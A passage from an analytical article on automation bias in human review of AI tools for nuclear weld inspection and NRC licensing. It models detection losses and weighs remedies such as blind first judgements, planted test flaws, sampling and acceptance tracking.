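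| 95% | Flagged only | 0% | 6.9 |
| 80% | Full, half as effective | 45% | 12.6 |
| 80% | Flagged only | 0% | 21.6 |

The first row is the best case for requiring human verification. The tool alone loses five items and the person alone loses ten, but together they lose 2.4. Even if the reviewer has become half as good at finding the tool's misses, the plant is slightly better off than with the tool alone.

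With the better tool, flagged-only review loses 6.9 items. That is fewer than the unaided person loses, but more than the five the tool would lose with no human check, because the reviewer cannot recover the tool's misses and rejects 1.9 correct flags. The reviewer also removes false calls, a benefit the formula leaves out. This prevents unnecessary repairs to sound metal, but it does more to save the plant money than to protect against cracks.

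Whether reviewing only the items a tool flags is safer than the old practice of unaided review depends almost entirely on the tool. With these values, it is safer only if the tool catches more than about 92 per cent of the significant items. PNNL's April 2025 result for dissimilar metal welds was 92.5 per cent, but it was too uncertain to show whether the model exceeded that threshold.

Under full review, reviewers of the 95 per cent tool must find at least 38 per cent of its misses to make up for the correct flags they dismiss. Bertović's trainees found 42 per cent and dismissed only about 1 per cent of correct entries, which reduced losses from 8.3 per 100 for the planted reports alone to 5.7, though the result was fairly close. The 90 per cent in the table's first row is probably optimistic even for an attentive analyst, because the flaws a tool misses tend to be faint ones that people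 also struggle to find.

Reviewers' wrong dismissals of correct flags also deserve more attention than they usually get. They make up 1.9 of the 2.4 losses in the best case, so persuading reviewers to search harder for misses would barely improve it. Wrong dismissals may also become more common if a tool raises many false alarms. Bertović writes that false alarms reduce trust and that several accidents happened after operators had ignored warnings. In military experiments, between 55 and 84 per cent of participants underused a target detection aid after seeing it fail. If reviewers dismissed 10 per cent of correct flags, flagged-only review with the better tool would lose 14.5 items, clearly more than the unaided person would.

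Nobody can yet fill in the table for the tools that draft and review licensing documents, because the published trials don't measure what share of material omissions the tools or their reviewers find.

### Slow review has its own risks

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and many put people under time pressure, whereas a licensing review takes months. In a paper on AI that summarises, checks and flags safety evidence for reviewers, Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, considers what automation bias would look like in such a review. Stein asks, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

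Slow review helps, according to Stein, because reviewers have time to think, several people look at a difficult issue, and each has to write down reasons that others can challenge. But these protections weaken if the written reasons merely repeat the AI's output. The NRC's review companion supplies a reason with every section it proposes for a light review, so a busy reviewer could easily repeat that reason without meaning to.

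Stein then sets out four dangers that build up over months or years. Reviewers get used to a reliable tool and begin to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. They hand over to the tool the tiring work of reading a very long submission in full. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand lose the skill to recognise a faulty check. And each person in a long chain of review may assume that somebody else has checked the AI.

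The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Stein acknowledges this and presents the paper as an attempt to anticipate failures before they become routine. Its main organisational example is the American Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to training and culture that had encouraged unwarranted trust in the system's classifications. The case supports the claim that an organisation can turn human oversight into a formality, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who have six months to work and a library to consult.

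Medical research in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* more directly supports the claim that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Safety analyses are among the hardest outputs to verify, and the Farley example showed how hard it is to verify even a single pressure.

Stein also points out that the NRC already has detailed guidance on how people and automation should share work, but applies it to the control rooms and equipment of the companies it regulates. Stein wants the agency to apply the same discipline to its own reviews.

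### What the remedies would cost

Stein recommends that a qualified person form a first judgement on safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's output. This should help most with omissions, because a person who has not seen the AI's flags cannot be reassured by their absence. Stein bases the recommendation on what is known about the bias, not on a trial of the remedy. However, in the medical studies Stein cites, clinicians changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The person therefore needs to record the first judgement and give a reason for any later change.

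Reading tubes blind takes up time that the tool was meant to save. At 90 minutes each, seven of a vessel head's 70 tubes would take ten and a half hours. EPRI argues that its tool's speed makes independent review more practical, which is fair provided the plant uses some of the saved hours for that review.

Planted errors have somewhat better support. Stein reports that aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them. Bertović's results fit this. Telling trainees that the software was "not always correct" had no measurable effect, but those who caught a first error early went on to accept 2.86 of the seven on average, compared with 4.12 for those who caught one later. However, more careful trainees may have done better on both counts. Planted errors are also the most direct way to measure *h* and *d*. A nuclear plant would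 hide some known flaws from the tool's list of flags, leave others on it, and count how many of each its analysts accept as real.

Whether people catch a tool's mistakes is easier to test in inspection because developers can already insert virtual flaws into recordings, but doing this well takes a lot of work. Virkkunen and colleagues had to collect new flaws and backgrounds for their second exercise because the first had become repetitive enough for inspectors to recognise patterns. Participation also fell when the task grew, and only five of the 23 data sets sent out came back. A plant would need to insert many flaws to measure the detection rate precisely, since finding 9 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent. Someone would also have to keep a secret list of the inserted flaws and remove them all before the results became a quality record.

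The tests should also be unannounced, because inspectors who know they are being tested may not work as they normally do. Bertović describes highly experienced inspectors who spent hours on an area they would normally finish much faster, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. They returned to their usual pace once they were sure of their anonymity.

Sampling unflagged items is the only one of these remedies that directly checks for real misses under flagged-only review. It is mainly useful for estimating the tool's miss rate, since it recovers few misses itself. If an analyst reads a random tenth of the unflagged data and finds 90 per cent of the flaws there, the reviewer catches 9 per cent of the tool's misses instead of none, and the losses in the table fall from 6.9 to 6.45. Estimating the miss rate also requires reading many regions. Reading 300 unflagged regions without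 finding a flaw shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 per cent contain one. Among the 9,700 unflagged regions of the invented inspection in the first section, there could still be nearly 100 missed flaws.

Results therefore have to accumulate over many outages, preferably at many plants that use the same model. Sampling is much more practical for condition reports, which arrive by the thousand and take minutes each to read.

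Practice without the tool is meant to preserve skill. Some evidence suggests that practice improves detection if people learn how they did. In *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, nine inspectors in advanced training used software that showed their hits, misses and false calls after each image. Their detection improved quickly, though nine people are too few to settle the matter. In research for the NRC on flaws that analysts had missed at Harris and at the Palisades plant in Michigan, PNNL also suggested more training in recognising signals. Practice would take staff time, and the plant would have to keep the older software and procedures in working order. But the plant would learn how well its analysts do alone, which it needs to know to judge whether the tool is an improvement.

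Tracking how often reviewers accept the tool's output is the easiest check, since software can log it automatically. Stein suggests that if reviewers change the output less often over time, this may be an early sign of automation bias. It may equally mean that the tool has improved. If a tool sorts 98 of 100 application sections correctly, a reviewer who catches both mistakes accepts 98 per cent of its proposals, and one who reads nothing accepts 100 per cent. A manager would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart using a month's figures. Reviewers who know they are being tracked could also reject a few harmless proposals to look diligent.

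A record of what people examined would be more informative than a count of what they accepted. In Bertović's recordings, closer examination was associated with fewer accepted misses, and a plant could log which unflagged regions an analyst enlarged and for how long. Analysts may well object to that level of surveillance. Using the log only in anonymous totals would address some of the objection, but the plant would not know which analyst needs help.
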